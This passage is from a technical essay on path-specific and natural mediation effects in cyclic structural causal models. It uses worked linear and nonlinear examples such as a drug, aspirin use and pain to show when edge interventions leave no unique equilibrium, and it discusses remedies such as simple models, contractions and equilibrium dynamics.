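| 0 | 0 | $M = Y + U_M,\ Y = U_Y$ | $U_M + U_Y$ | $U_Y$ |
| 1 | 1 | $M = U_M,\ Y = M + U_Y$ | $U_M$ | $U_M + U_Y$ |
| 1 | 0 | $M = U_M,\ Y = U_Y$ | $U_M$ | $U_Y$ |
| 0 | 1 | $M = Y + U_M,\ Y = M + U_Y$ | none | none |

In the last row, adding the two equations and cancelling $M + Y$ gives

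$$0 = U_M + U_Y.$$

If the background factors are independent and vary continuously, this condition holds with probability zero, so almost no patient has an equilibrium. A patient who did meet it would have infinitely many equilibria.

The feedback loop is inactive in both worlds the analyst wants to compare. Pain affects aspirin use only without the drug, and aspirin affects pain only with it. The edge intervention combines the untreated patient's habit with the treated patient's stomach, which creates a loop with a gain of 1.

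The natural effects still exist, because they require only node interventions. In the untreated world, aspirin is $M_0 = U_M + U_Y$. Fixing it at that amount and giving the drug produces pain of $Y_{1,M_0} = U_M + 2U_Y$. Subtracting $Y_0 = U_Y$ gives a natural direct effect of $U_M + U_Y$. The natural indirect effect is 0 and the total effect is $U_M$. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because the drug and aspirin interact. Sorting by first arrow gives an indirect effect of 0, from the third row, but leaves the direct effect undefined.

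Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen advise using edge interventions only where one can at least imagine a treatment that acts along the chosen arrows. Here, such a treatment could be a version of the drug that makes the stomach sensitive to aspirin but doesn't stop patients from taking aspirin for pain. If each day's aspirin responds to the previous day's pain, the pain of a patient on this version would change by $U_M + U_Y$ every day. For a patient with positive background factors, it would keep getting worse. The manufacturer would want to know that there is no equilibrium, and the natural direct effect does not reveal this.

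The example has a loop gain of exactly 1, but larger gains also cause problems. Suppose untreated patients take $p$ units of aspirin for each unit of pain, and each unit of aspirin causes $q$ units of pain in treated patients, whose dose is always 0 or 1. The model is still simple for any $p$ and $q$, and the combination in the last row has a loop gain of $pq$. The equilibrium disappears only if $pq = 1$, but if $pq$ is greater than 1, day-by-day adjustment moves away from the solution. This happens for a wide range of coefficients, and neither the treated nor the untreated patients show any feedback that might warn the analyst.

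### One arrow out of six

The next example is linear, and its loops are active throughout. Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues (2015), in *backShift*, point out that a feedback system can settle even though one of its loops has a gain above 1, provided that other loops compensate. Blocking the others then makes the system diverge. The antacid model with gains of 1.2 and −0.9 is of this kind. They therefore require every loop gain to have an absolute value below 1, and add that the feedback models of practical interest also have a spectral radius below 1. The following model satisfies both conditions:

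$$\begin{aligned} x_1 &= 0.5x_2 - 0.4x_3 + u_1,\\ x_2 &= 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_3 + u_2,\\ x_3 &= 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + u_3. \end{aligned}$$

Its largest loop gain in absolute value is 0.8, for the loop between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Its spectral radius is about 0.81, so repeated updating converges to the equilibrium.

In a linear model, a group of equations is uniquely solvable exactly when the corresponding block of

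$$I - B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0.4 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -2 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a nonzero determinant. These determinants, known as principal minors, are 1 for each single equation, 0.75 for equations 1 and 2, 1.8 for equations 1 and 3, 0.75 for equations 2 and 3, and 0.9 for all three. The model is therefore simple. It also settles after any node intervention, because fixing one variable leaves a single loop with a gain of 0.25 or −0.8.

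Now hold the signal from $x_3$ to $x_1$ at its reference value. With all background terms at zero, every variable is 0 at the reference setting, so the signal is 0 and the term $-0.4x_3$ drops out of the first equation. The variable $x_3$ is still free to move, and $x_2$ still receives its actual value. The determinant becomes

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -2 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (1 - 0.25) + 0.5(-0.5 - 1) = 0.$$

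At the reference setting, the first equation gives $x_2 = 2x_1$, the third then gives $x_3 = 3x_1$, and the second holds automatically. Every point $(t, 2t, 3t)$ is a solution, so the system now has a line of equilibria instead of exactly one, even though the signal is fixed at the value it already had.

For other values of the background terms, add three times the first equation, twice the second and the third. The variables on the two sides cancel, leaving

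$$0 = 3u_1 + 2u_2 + u_3.$$

Changing any single background term from zero violates this condition, so there is no solution. In the full model, raising $u_1$ by 1 raises $x_3$ by 2.5, but the part of this effect that does not pass through the arrow from $x_3$ to $x_1$ is undefined. If the three variables update step by step, they never settle and eventually rise by constant amounts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 per step.

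The model has five loops. The three loops between pairs of variables have gains of 0.25 ($x_1$ and $x_2$), 0.25 ($x_2$ and $x_3$) and −0.8 ($x_1$ and $x_3$). The two loops through all three variables have gains of 0.5 ($x_1 \to x_3 \to x_2 \to x_1$) and −0.1 (the opposite direction). Any two of these loops share a variable, so the determinant is 1 minus the sum of the gains, or 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Both negative loops use the arrow from $x_3$ to $x_1$. Fixing the signal on that arrow removes them, and the gains of the other three loops add up to 1, so the determinant becomes 0.

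The remaining arrows can be treated in the same way:

| Arrow held at its reference value | Sum of remaining loop gains | Determinant | Effect of raising $u_1$ by 1 on $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| $x_2 \to x_1$ | −0.65 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| $x_3 \to x_1$ | 1 | 0 | none |
| $x_1 \to x_2$ | −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| $x_3 \to x_2$ | −0.65 | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| $x_1 \to x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
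| $x_2 \to x_3$ | −0.05 | 1.05 | 1.90 |

Only one of the six arrows causes a failure. With any of the other five, the system still converges.

No node intervention can reproduce the harmful cut, because stopping the loop between $x_1$ and $x_3$ by fixing a variable means fixing $x_1$ or $x_3$, which also stops both loops through all three variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that if the variables of one loop are a subset of another's, isolating a loop may require deleting arrows.

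This example also depends on exact numbers, but nearby numbers are little better. Suppose that the coefficient of $x_1$ in the third equation is not exactly 2:

| Coefficient | Total effect of $u_1$ on $x_3$ | Effect with the signal from $x_3$ to $x_1$ held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.43 | 86 |
| 2 | 2.5 | none |
| 2.1 | 2.57 | −94 |

A researcher who estimated this coefficient to within 5% would know the total effect quite precisely but not the sign of the path-specific effect. And at 2.1, the system with the fixed signal moves away from its equilibrium.

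### Which arrows can cause a failure

In a linear model, fixing the signal on an arrow can remove the equilibrium only if the arrow lies on a loop. An arrow outside every loop doesn't affect any loop gain, so fixing its signal leaves the determinant of $I - B$ unchanged. Arrows in an isolated loop, which shares no variable with another loop, can't cause this problem either. The loop contributes a factor of 1 minus its gain to the determinant, and fixing the signal on any of its arrows ends the feedback and changes that factor to 1. The aspirin model has one isolated loop, which is why its simple-path split existed. Lacerda and colleagues prove a related result: if all the loops in a linear model are isolated, the model's stability depends only on the stability of each loop.

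An edge intervention can therefore remove a linear model's unique equilibrium only if some of the model's loops overlap. The bathtub fits this rule because it has two loops that share the depth $D$, although it seems to have only one. In its equilibrium equation $D = D + (I - O)$, depth acts on itself with a gain of 1, and the loop through the drain has a gain of −1. Cutting the arrow to the drain leaves only the loop with a gain of 1.

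Both rules can fail in nonlinear models. In the model of the drug with two effects, the arrows from the drug are not part of any loop, and the loop between aspirin and pain is isolated. But the dose determines the loop gain, so using different doses in the two equations changes the gain.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to arrows

Bongers and colleagues restrict their theorem to node interventions, which they call perfect interventions. They say that several other kinds, such as changes to a variable's mechanism, are at least as relevant, but they do not analyze them. The two simple SCMs above show that the theorem does not hold for edge interventions.

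Turning the edge intervention into a node intervention shows why. In the linear model, we can add a variable $N = x_3$ on the arrow from $x_3$ to $x_1$ and replace $x_3$ with $N$ in the first equation. The enlarged model has the same equilibrium, and fixing $N$ is the same as fixing the signal on the arrow. But the enlarged model is not simple, because when $N$ is given from outside, the three original equations have a determinant of 0. Bongers and colleagues prove that removing variables from a simple SCM, by solving for them and substituting, leaves a simple SCM. Adding a variable may not, even if it only copies another variable. Whether a model is simple therefore depends on which intermediate variables the modeller includes.

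The drug with two effects can be split in the same way, into one variable that acts on aspirin use and another that acts on the stomach. Bongers and colleagues discuss a similar model with two separate causes,

$$X_3 = X_1X_4 + U_3, \qquad X_4 = X_2X_3 + U_4,$$

and give it as an example in which every subset of the equations is uniquely solvable. Strictly, this is true only if the product $X_1X_2$ can never equal 1. Fixing both causes at 1 leaves $0 = U_3 + U_4$, the same contradiction as before.

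Some of these failures can be detected from the graph alone. Desai and colleagues describe a procedure that tries to pair each equilibrium equation with a different unknown that appears in it. With the pump running, the bathtub's equations are $I = O$ and $O = 1$. Depth appears in neither, so no complete pairing exists, and for almost any inflow and pump rate there is no equilibrium. In the three-variable model, a complete pairing exists even with the signal fixed, so finding that the determinant is 0 requires the numerical values. Desai and colleagues give a similar example from control engineering, in which two quantities respond equally to one input and a controller is meant to keep a target difference between them. A complete pairing exists there too, but the difference is always zero.

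*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) includes a numerical check in its definition of an intervention. It treats an intervention as an edit to the model and then recomputes the strongly connected components, the largest groups of variables in which each can be reached from every other along arrows. The intervention counts as well defined if every recomputed component is uniquely solvable. The paper does not discuss edge interventions, but the same test would reject fixing the signal from $x_3$ to $x_1$ and accept fixing the signal on any of the other five arrows.

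## Restricting the analysis to uniquely solvable systems

One response to these failures is to analyse only models whose equations always have exactly one solution. Simple SCMs are enough for natural direct and indirect effects, because these need only node interventions. Effects along chosen arrows need a stronger condition. Both restrictions rule out some ordinary systems.

### Unique solvability and simple models

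Let $S$ be a group of variables, with values $v_S$ and equations $f_S$. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to $S$ if there is a function $g_S$ such that, for almost every value $u$ of the background factors and for all values $v$ of the variables,

$$v_S = f_S(v, u) \iff v_S = g_S\big(v_{pa(S)\setminus S},\, u\big).$$

Here $pa(S)\setminus S$ is the set of direct causes of $S$ that lie outside $S$. The function $g_S$ takes their values and returns the group's only solution. Bongers and colleagues also require $g_S$ to be measurable, so that its outputs have a probability distribution, and prove that such a function exists whenever the solution is unique. A simple SCM meets the condition for every group of its variables, which means 7 groups in a model of three variables and 1,023 in a model of ten.

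For a linear group that passes the determinant test from the previous section, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give a formula for the solution. If $B_{SS}$ holds the coefficients within the group and $B_{SR}$ the coefficients from the remaining variables $R$ into it, then

$$v_S = (I - B_{SS})^{-1}\big(B_{SR}\,v_R + u_S\big).$$

In the aspirin model, the only determinant that can be zero is $1 - bc$, so the model is simple whenever the loop gain $bc$ differs from 1. The version with a gain of 1.6 is therefore simple even though the patient's pain moves away from its equilibrium, because simplicity guarantees that there is one solution but not that the system will reach it.

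Bongers and colleagues prove that a simple SCM has exactly one observational distribution, one distribution after each node intervention and one distribution for each counterfactual. These results follow because three operations turn a simple SCM into another simple SCM:

- **Fixing variables.** In any group of equations, the fixed variables are now constants. The other equations in the group formed a group of their own in the original model, so they still have one solution.
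- **Removing variables (marginalization).** The modeller solves for the unwanted variables and substitutes the result into the other equations. Solving a group of the new equations then amounts to solving a larger group of the old ones.
- **Making a twin model.** The two copies share only background factors. Any group in the twin model therefore splits into one group from each copy, and each has one solution.

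Marginalization also leaves every counterfactual about the remaining variables unchanged. A researcher studying a drug, aspirin and pain can therefore drop diet and sleep from a simple model without altering the natural effects through aspirin. But paths through diet or sleep merge into the remaining arrows, so the researcher can no longer separate them in the smaller model.

### Natural effects in simple models

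Calculating $Y_{x,M_{x^*}}$ requires only node interventions, and in a simple SCM each of these has one solution for almost every patient. The natural direct and indirect effects then have one value per patient, and their averages exist whenever the outcomes have finite means. The composition law also holds, because fixing the mediator at the value it already had cannot introduce a second solution.

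The order of the quantifiers in the definition matters. Suppose that, with aspirin fixed at $m$, a second loop between pain and sleep has a gain of 1 for patients with $U_M = m$ and a smaller gain for everyone else. For any one value of $m$, almost no patient has a gain of 1. But if each patient's baseline aspirin is $M_0 = U_M$, then holding patients at their own baselines gives all of them a gain of 1. Unique solvability excludes this case because it requires almost every patient to have a unique solution at all values of $m$ simultaneously.

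A natural effect can be well defined and still fail to predict the result of an actual intervention. In the antacid model with loop gains of 1.2 and −0.9, the total effect is about 1.43. The model is simple, since the determinants for its groups are 1, −0.2, 1.9 and 0.7, all nonzero. With the antacid held at its baseline of 0 and the dose at 1, the equations reduce to $Y = 1 + 1.2Y$, so the natural direct effect is −5. The natural indirect effect is 6.43, and the two add up to the total effect. But if someone actually held a patient's antacid at 0, the patient would get steadily worse instead of improving by 5.

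### A separate value on every arrow

An edge intervention can leave even a simple SCM without an equilibrium, as the previous section showed. To exclude this, we require the arrow condition for $\alpha$, the set of arrows whose signals the analyst wants to fix. For almost every value of the background factors, and for every choice of constants set separately on the arrows in $\alpha$, the edited equations must have exactly one solution.

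A linear model meets this condition when $I - B$ still has a nonzero determinant after one sets the coefficients of the arrows in $\alpha$ to zero. The three-variable model of the previous section has six arrows and therefore 64 possible sets. The determinant becomes zero only when removing the arrows breaks both loops with negative gains and leaves all three loops with positive gains intact. Only the set that contains just the arrow from $x_3$ to $x_1$ does this, so an analyst could safely use the model for questions about any other set.

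Relay variables, like the variable $N$ that copied $x_3$ in the previous section, connect this condition to simple SCMs. With a relay on every arrow, each cause acts on each effect through its own copy. This enlarged model is simple exactly when the original model meets the arrow condition for every set of arrows, because solving a group of equations in the enlarged model is the same as solving the original equations with some signals fixed. A relay outside the group is a constant, which fixes the signal on its arrow. A relay inside the group passes on its cause's value, which is a constant if the cause lies outside the group.

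### Splitting the treatment

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, put relays of this kind on the arrows that leave the treatment and give them a physical meaning. Their example is again the nicotine-free cigarette, which separates nicotine from everything else in a cigarette. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components do not affect blood pressure. The outcome with a nicotine-free cigarette then equals Pearl's nested counterfactual, in which someone smokes but has the blood pressure of a non-smoker. A four-arm trial that gives people nicotine, the other components, both or neither could test the claim.

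For graphs without loops, it has been proved in general that a path-specific counterfactual equals the result of setting the components of the treatment separately, provided that no chosen route shares its first arrow with an omitted route. In a model with feedback, these components correspond to the two doses $x_M$ and $x_Y$ obtained by splitting the treatment by first arrow. This split needs the arrow condition only for the arrows that leave the treatment. If the treatment lies outside every loop, a linear model with a unique solution always meets the arrow condition, because those arrows do not affect the determinant.

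The equality with the natural effects does not carry over to systems with loops. The proof by Robins and colleagues requires that the component acting directly on the outcome have no effect on the mediator. In the aspirin model, this component does affect the mediator, because patients take aspirin for the pain that the drug causes directly. A four-arm trial would therefore measure the 1.67 obtained by splitting the effect by first arrow, not the natural direct effect of 1.

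Splitting the treatment also has an advantage, since nobody has to intervene on the mediator. Take the antacid model in which the aspirin and antacid terms cancel exactly, and suppose that the drug also leads patients to take half a unit of antacid:

$$M = Y, \qquad A = Y + 0.5x_A, \qquad Y = x_Y + M - A.$$

The solution is $Y = x_Y - 0.5x_A$, so the direct part is 1 and the part that starts with the antacid is −0.5. The natural effects through the antacid do not exist, because holding the antacid fixed leaves a loop with a gain of 1. The reverse was true of the drug with two effects in the previous section, where the natural effects existed but the split did not.

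### Contractions

Checking every set of arrows is impractical in a large model, since 30 arrows already give more than a billion sets. A single bound can replace all of these checks. Treat the cause $x$ as an outside input, and suppose there is a number $\kappa < 1$ such that every other equation satisfies

$$|f_i(x, v, u) - f_i(x, v', u)| \le \kappa \max_j |v_j - v'_j|$$

for all $x$, $u$, $v$ and $v'$. In words, if no variable changes by more than one unit, no equation's result changes by more than $\kappa$. Mathematicians call this a contraction in the maximum norm.

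The bound survives fixing any inputs. Consider two settings of the variables, $v$ and $v'$, after an edge intervention. In each equation, the fixed inputs have the same values under both settings, so only the remaining inputs can differ, and they differ by at most $\max_j |v_j - v'_j|$. The result therefore still changes by at most $\kappa$ times that amount. This holds even if different equations receive different doses. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the edited equations have exactly one solution, and repeated updating leads to it from any starting point. (The theorem needs each variable's range to be a closed set, such as the whole number line, and the updates must stay within it.)

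The same bound limits the size of effects. If a change in dose or background factors changes each equation's result by at most $\delta$, the solution moves by at most $\delta/(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa = 0.8$, as in the aspirin model, one more unit of the drug can move aspirin and pain by at most 5 units each, and the actual changes are 3 and 2.5. In such a model, a small change in a coefficient cannot move a path-specific effect from 86 to −94, the way it did in the three-variable model.

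For a linear model, $\kappa$ is the largest row sum of $|B|$, the matrix of absolute coefficients, so it depends on the units of measurement. If aspirin is counted in half-units, the coefficient from pain to aspirin becomes 1.6 and the test fails for the same patients. Requiring the spectral radius of $|B|$ to be below 1 avoids this dependence on units, and is the same condition that makes sums over walks converge absolutely. Removing arrows cannot increase this radius, so the condition still holds after every edge intervention. The powers of the edited matrix $B'$ therefore still have a finite sum, which is the inverse of $I - B'$.

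The two tests are closely related. If the spectral radius of $|B|$ is below 1, some choice of units makes the model a contraction in the maximum norm. Let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones and

$$w = (I - |B|)^{-1}\mathbf 1, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad |B|\,w = w - \mathbf 1.$$

Measuring variable $i$ in units of size $w_i$ turns its row sum into $(w_i - 1)/w_i$, which is below 1. In the aspirin model, $w$ is 3 for aspirin and 2.5 for pain, which gives $\kappa = 2/3$.

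The three-variable model fails the test, as it should, because the spectral radius of $|B|$ is about 1.32. It would pass if every coefficient were a quarter smaller. However, a model can fail the test and still have a unique solution when a signal is fixed. The aspirin model with a gain of 1.6 also fails, but its only loop is isolated, so fixing any signal leaves a unique solution.

Saha and colleagues prove related theorems for a larger family of norms, which includes the Euclidean norm. An SCM that is a contraction in any of these norms is simple. They also consider shift–scale interventions, which replace an equation $f_j$ with $a_j f_j + b_j$. If no $a_j$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, the twin model stays simple, so counterfactuals remain unique. Several such interventions in sequence are equivalent to one of the same kind. The twin model also stays simple with larger factors if the largest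 $|a_j|$ multiplied by $\kappa$ is below 1.

Their example is a loop between consumption and income, in which each unit of income adds 0.5 to consumption and each unit of consumption adds 0.4 to income. A reform multiplies the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1. At the new equilibrium, average consumption is about 29% higher and average income about 82% higher.

The factor of 0.8 applies to the whole income equation, including its constant and its random shocks. Shift–scale interventions cannot weaken one input to an equation and leave the others alone, so the theorem does not cover edge interventions. The following model shows that the gap is real:

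$$\begin{aligned} x_1 &= k(x_3 + x_4) + u_1, & x_2 &= k(x_3 - x_4) + u_2,\\ x_3 &= k(x_1 + x_2) + u_3, & x_4 &= k(x_1 - x_2) + u_4, \end{aligned}$$

with $k = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. Each update multiplies every Euclidean distance by about 0.87, so the theorems apply. Now fix the signals between $x_2$ and $x_4$, in both directions, at 0. With no background factors, every multiple of (1.618, 1, 1.618, 1) is a solution, and for most other background values there is none. Saha and colleagues point out that their results extend to any intervention that preserves the contraction. Edge interventions always do so in the maximum norm, but not in the Euclidean one.

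### Treating a loop as one block

A coarser option is to treat each strongly connected component as a single block and model only its inputs and outputs. The blocks form a graph without loops. Bongers and colleagues show that if each component is uniquely solvable, replacing its equations with their solution gives a model without loops that has the same observational distribution. The replacement does not preserve the effects of interventions inside a block. In the aspirin model, solving for $M$ and $Y$ leaves two equations that depend only on the dose and the background factors. Fixing aspirin in the solved model would therefore leave pain unchanged, whereas in the original model each unit of aspirin adds 0.5 to pain.

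Whether a path-specific effect survives this treatment depends on where its routes diverge. Suppose that aspirin and pain both disturb sleep, and that lost sleep does not affect either of them:

$$L = 0.1M + 0.2Y.$$

One unit of the drug reduces the patient's sleep by 0.3 hours through the arrow from aspirin to sleep and by 0.5 hours through the arrow from pain to sleep. These routes differ only in which arrow they take out of the block. Fixing the signal on either arrow cannot affect the loop, because no arrow leads from sleep back into the block. Splitting the effect between the two arrows therefore requires only that the block have a unique equilibrium at each dose, even if the equations are nonlinear.

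Routes that enter the block through different arrows, such as $X \to M$ and $X \to Y$, require solving the loop with a different dose in each equation. In a linear model this is always possible, because the dose does not affect the determinant. In a nonlinear model the dose can change the loop gain, so the arrow condition must hold for the entering arrows. If the drug reaches the block through two separate variables outside the block, one acting on aspirin and one on pain, a simple SCM is enough, because its block has a unique solution for every combination of the two variables' values.

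The analyst loses the causal paths inside the block and can no longer ask what would happen to pain if aspirin stayed at its baseline. Such questions are often the reason for doing a mediation analysis. Recovering these paths requires further assumptions. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*, describe each block by its equilibrium distribution and note that the effect of an intervention inside it depends on the process assumed to produce that distribution. They choose a Gibbs sampler, which updates one variable at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the others. With that choice, fixing one variable has the same effect on the rest of the block as observing it at that value.

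In the aspirin model, fixing aspirin one unit higher raises average pain by 0.5 under the structural equations. Under the Gibbs sampler, it raises average pain by 0.79 if the background factors are independent and normal with equal variances. This is also the difference in average pain between patients on the same dose whose aspirin intake differs by one unit, and it is larger than 0.5 because patients in pain also take more aspirin. The equilibrium distribution is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which is right by observing the block.

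### Effects without a path

Path-specific analysis assumes that a cause with no route to an outcome has no effect on it. A unique solution for the model as a whole does not guarantee this. Bongers and colleagues give an example with four variables:

- $x_1$ equals a background factor.
- $x_2$ must equal 1 if $x_1 = x_3$, and must equal $x_2 + 1$ otherwise.
- $x_3$ must equal itself.
- $x_4$ equals $x_3$.

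The equation for $x_3$ allows any value, but the equation for $x_2$ has a solution only if $x_3 = x_1$. The model therefore has exactly one solution, with $x_4 = x_3 = x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $x_4$ by 1, so the total effect is 1, but it cannot be assigned to any path because no path leads from $x_1$ to $x_4$.

Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, had found this behaviour in a model of seven binary variables, none of which acts directly on itself. One loop in the model has two possible states. A second loop, downstream of the first, has a solution only if the first loop's state matches the values of two other causes. Those causes therefore determine the first loop's state, even though no causal path leads from them to it. The example refuted Pearl and Dechter's earlier claim that d-separation is valid in discrete models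 with feedback as long as the background factors determine every variable.

The remedy is ancestral unique solvability, which requires every group of variables that contains all of its own direct and indirect causes to have a unique solution by itself. Equations elsewhere in the model then cannot narrow the group's solutions, because there is only one. Simple SCMs meet this condition. So do linear models with a unique solution, because the determinant of $I - B$ is nonzero and equals the determinant for such a group times the determinant for the remaining variables, so the group's determinant must also be nonzero.

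Pearl suggested to Neal that the analysis should instead require some scheme of updating each variable from its direct causes that leads to the unique solution from any starting state. Information then travels only along arrows. Neal's example does not meet this requirement, because under any order of updating, the downstream loop flips back and forth forever from some starting states. A system whose update map is a contraction in the maximum norm does meet it.

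### What the restriction excludes

A simple SCM cannot have two equilibria for the same patient and dose. The restriction therefore excludes light switches, gene circuits that keep a cell in one of two states, and the binary aspirin model, in which pain persists after the drug has gone. Such systems are often interesting because a temporary cause has a lasting effect.

Restricting the range of doses sometimes helps. Suppose that aspirin matches pain, and that its effect on pain levels off at high amounts:

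$$M = Y, \qquad Y = X + 2\tanh(M),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0. At $X = 0$ there are three equilibria, with pain at about −1.92, 0 and 1.92. Once the dose exceeds about 0.53, only one remains. Raising the dose from 1 to 2 therefore has a definite total effect, about 1.01, but comparing any dose with no drug at all does not.

The restriction also excludes some well-behaved systems, such as the bathtub, whose depth cancels out of its own equation. The running total in a controller with integral action also cancels out of its own equation, although a room with such a controller settles at exactly the chosen temperature. The antacid model with exact cancellation is not simple either, even though the drug has a definite total effect in it. Bongers and colleagues note that most of their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that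 it may be possible to relax some of them.

Requiring the system to be a contraction excludes still more systems. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound must hold over the whole range of the variables, and that many realistic feedback systems break it somewhere but still have unique equilibria. For example, the antacid whose relief grows with the cube of the amount has exactly one equilibrium at every dose and meets the arrow condition for every set of arrows, but its slope has no upper limit. The bound is also hard to verify for a black-box simulator.

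For a particular study, it is therefore better to check unique solvability under the interventions its question involves than to require a simple SCM or a contraction. These general conditions are most useful when the analyst does not yet know which questions will come up, or when there are too many variables to check each intervention separately.

### Estimating effects from data

Uniqueness gives an effect a value but does not show how to estimate it. Methods for estimating effects from observational data usually rely on d-separation, which can fail in nonlinear loops. The model with two separate causes from the previous section, $X_3 = X_1X_4 + U_3$ and $X_4 = X_2X_3 + U_4$, shows why. By d-separation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ should be independent given $X_3$ and $X_4$. But if $p_i$ is the density of $X_i$ for the two causes and of $U_i$ for the two background factors, the joint density is

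$$p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\,p_3(x_3 - x_1x_4)\,p_4(x_4 - x_2x_3)\,|1 - x_1x_2|.$$

The last factor is the determinant of the loop. It couples $x_1$ and $x_2$, except in a linear model, where it is a constant.

A more cautious test, σ-separation, avoids the error. Unlike in d-separation, conditioning on a variable does not block a route that continues along an arrow to another variable in the same strongly connected component. Forré and Mooij's *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) uses σ-separation to extend Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for expressing the effects of interventions using observable quantities. The results apply to a class of models that includes every simple SCM. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs* (2025) applies the same rules to graphs in which each node stands for a cluster of variables.

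These rules concern node interventions. Natural effects also need $Y_{x,m}$ to be independent of $M_{x^*}$, which a loop between mediator and outcome generally violates. For example, suppose researchers randomise the dose in the aspirin model and record aspirin and pain, with background factors that are again independent and normal with equal variances. Pearl's formula for estimating the natural direct effect from such data then gives about 0.12, but the true value is 1. The formula subtracts 0.79 units of pain for each of the 3 extra units of aspirin, although each unit causes only 0.5.

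Teh and colleagues address confounding in equilibrium systems with an algorithm that chooses which covariates to adjust for. Users can require it to include or exclude particular covariates, for example to leave out one that is too expensive to measure. Their graphs relate what actually happened to what would have happened under one setting of the treatment. The graphs do not cover relations between outcomes under two different settings, so they do not cover nested counterfactuals, which combine two settings in one patient.

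## Defining effects as differences between equilibria

A second repair uses the system's dynamics. The system settles under the old setting, the setting changes, and the system settles again. The effect is the difference between the two equilibria. This definition can handle systems with several equilibria, such as the binary model in which pain outlasts the drug. It also excludes equilibria that the system would never reach, such as the −5 in the aspirin model with a loop gain of 1.6.

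### From differential equations to equations with loops

Suppose that aspirin use and pain each drift towards the level that the structural equations give them:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = r_M(aX + cY + U_M - M), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = r_Y(bM + dX + U_Y - Y).$$

The positive constants $r_M$ and $r_Y$ determine how fast $M$ and $Y$ adjust. Setting both rates of change to zero gives back the aspirin model, whatever the constants are. The patient reaches the equilibrium from every starting point if and only if the loop gain $bc$ is below 1. This condition keeps the total effects of 2.5 and 0.75 found earlier and rules out the −5.

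Mooij and colleagues give general conditions for this step. They call a system stable if it has exactly one equilibrium and converges to it from every starting state. To fix a variable $X_i$ at $\xi$, they add a term $\kappa(\xi - X_i)$ to its rate of change and let $\kappa$ grow without limit. They label each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from, so that it is clear which equation an intervention replaces. Solving each equation for its own variable, with the others held fixed, then gives an SCM, provided that the system is stable when the others are held fixed.

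They prove that, under these conditions, fixing variables in the differential equations and then deriving the SCM gives the same result as deriving the SCM first and then fixing the variables. If the system is also stable under the intervention, the SCM's solution is the state in which the system settles. Their example is a row of weights joined by springs. If someone holds one weight in a new place, friction brings the others to rest in new positions, and each position depends on those of its neighbours. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives a counterpart to this result for linear models in discrete time with random shocks.

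This directly supports total and controlled direct effects, because both compare the results of constant node interventions. Their usual formulas apply with the outcome's settled value in place of $Y$. Natural effects need one more step, since the mediator's settled value in one run becomes a constant in another. If a patient's background factors never changed, a researcher could wait until the patient settles at dose $x^*$, hold aspirin at its settled amount, change the dose to $x$ and wait again. The theorem doesn't cover edge interventions, and the solutions of the edited differential equations may never settle.

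### Following the system from its previous state

When there are several equilibria, the most natural choice is the one that the system reaches from its state before the intervention. In the binary model, $M = Y$ and $Y = M \text{ or } X$, a patient who starts without pain goes through three states:

| | Drug | Aspirin | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
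| After stopping | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Starting the drug changes pain by 1, but stopping it does not change pain. Under the standard definitions this is impossible, because reversing a change must reverse the sign of the total effect. Here pain at dose 0 depends on the previous state as well as the dose, so any statement of the effect must specify that state.

The S-shaped model from the previous section behaves similarly. If aspirin matches pain at once and pain adjusts gradually,

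$$\frac{dY}{dt} = X + 2\tanh(Y) - Y.$$

A patient starts at the lower equilibrium, with pain at −1.92 and a dose of 0. A dose of 0.5 raises pain to −1.10, and pain returns to −1.92 when the patient stops. A dose of 0.6 raises pain to 2.58, and stopping only brings it down to 1.92. The higher dose must last about 12 units of time to have this permanent effect, because pain falls back to −1.92 if the patient stops before it has risen above 0. The effect of a temporary treatment therefore depends on its duration as well as its dose.

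Following the system also requires knowing its dynamics, which the equilibrium equations do not determine. Suppose an untreated patient in the binary model has no pain but takes one aspirin for a sprained ankle, so $M = 1$ and $Y = 0$. If aspirin use responds first, it drops to 0 and the patient stays well. If pain responds first, it rises to 1 and persists. If both respond at the same moment, they swap values forever.

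### Choosing an equilibrium by rule

An analyst who does not know the dynamics can adopt a selection rule, such as "take the equilibrium with the least pain". Dadgostari and Nazemi make such a rule part of the model. Their equilibrium causal game specifies the players, their possible actions and payoffs, what counts as an equilibrium, and which equilibrium the players end up in. An intervention can change a variable, a payoff, the set of players or the selection rule itself. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. An arrow painted on the road can change which side they keep to without changing how bad a collision would be.

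Their results assume that the interventions being studied do not change the rule, except when they target the rule itself. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same assumption for counterfactuals about a particular system. It also requires the selected equilibrium to be consistent with what the analyst has observed of that system.

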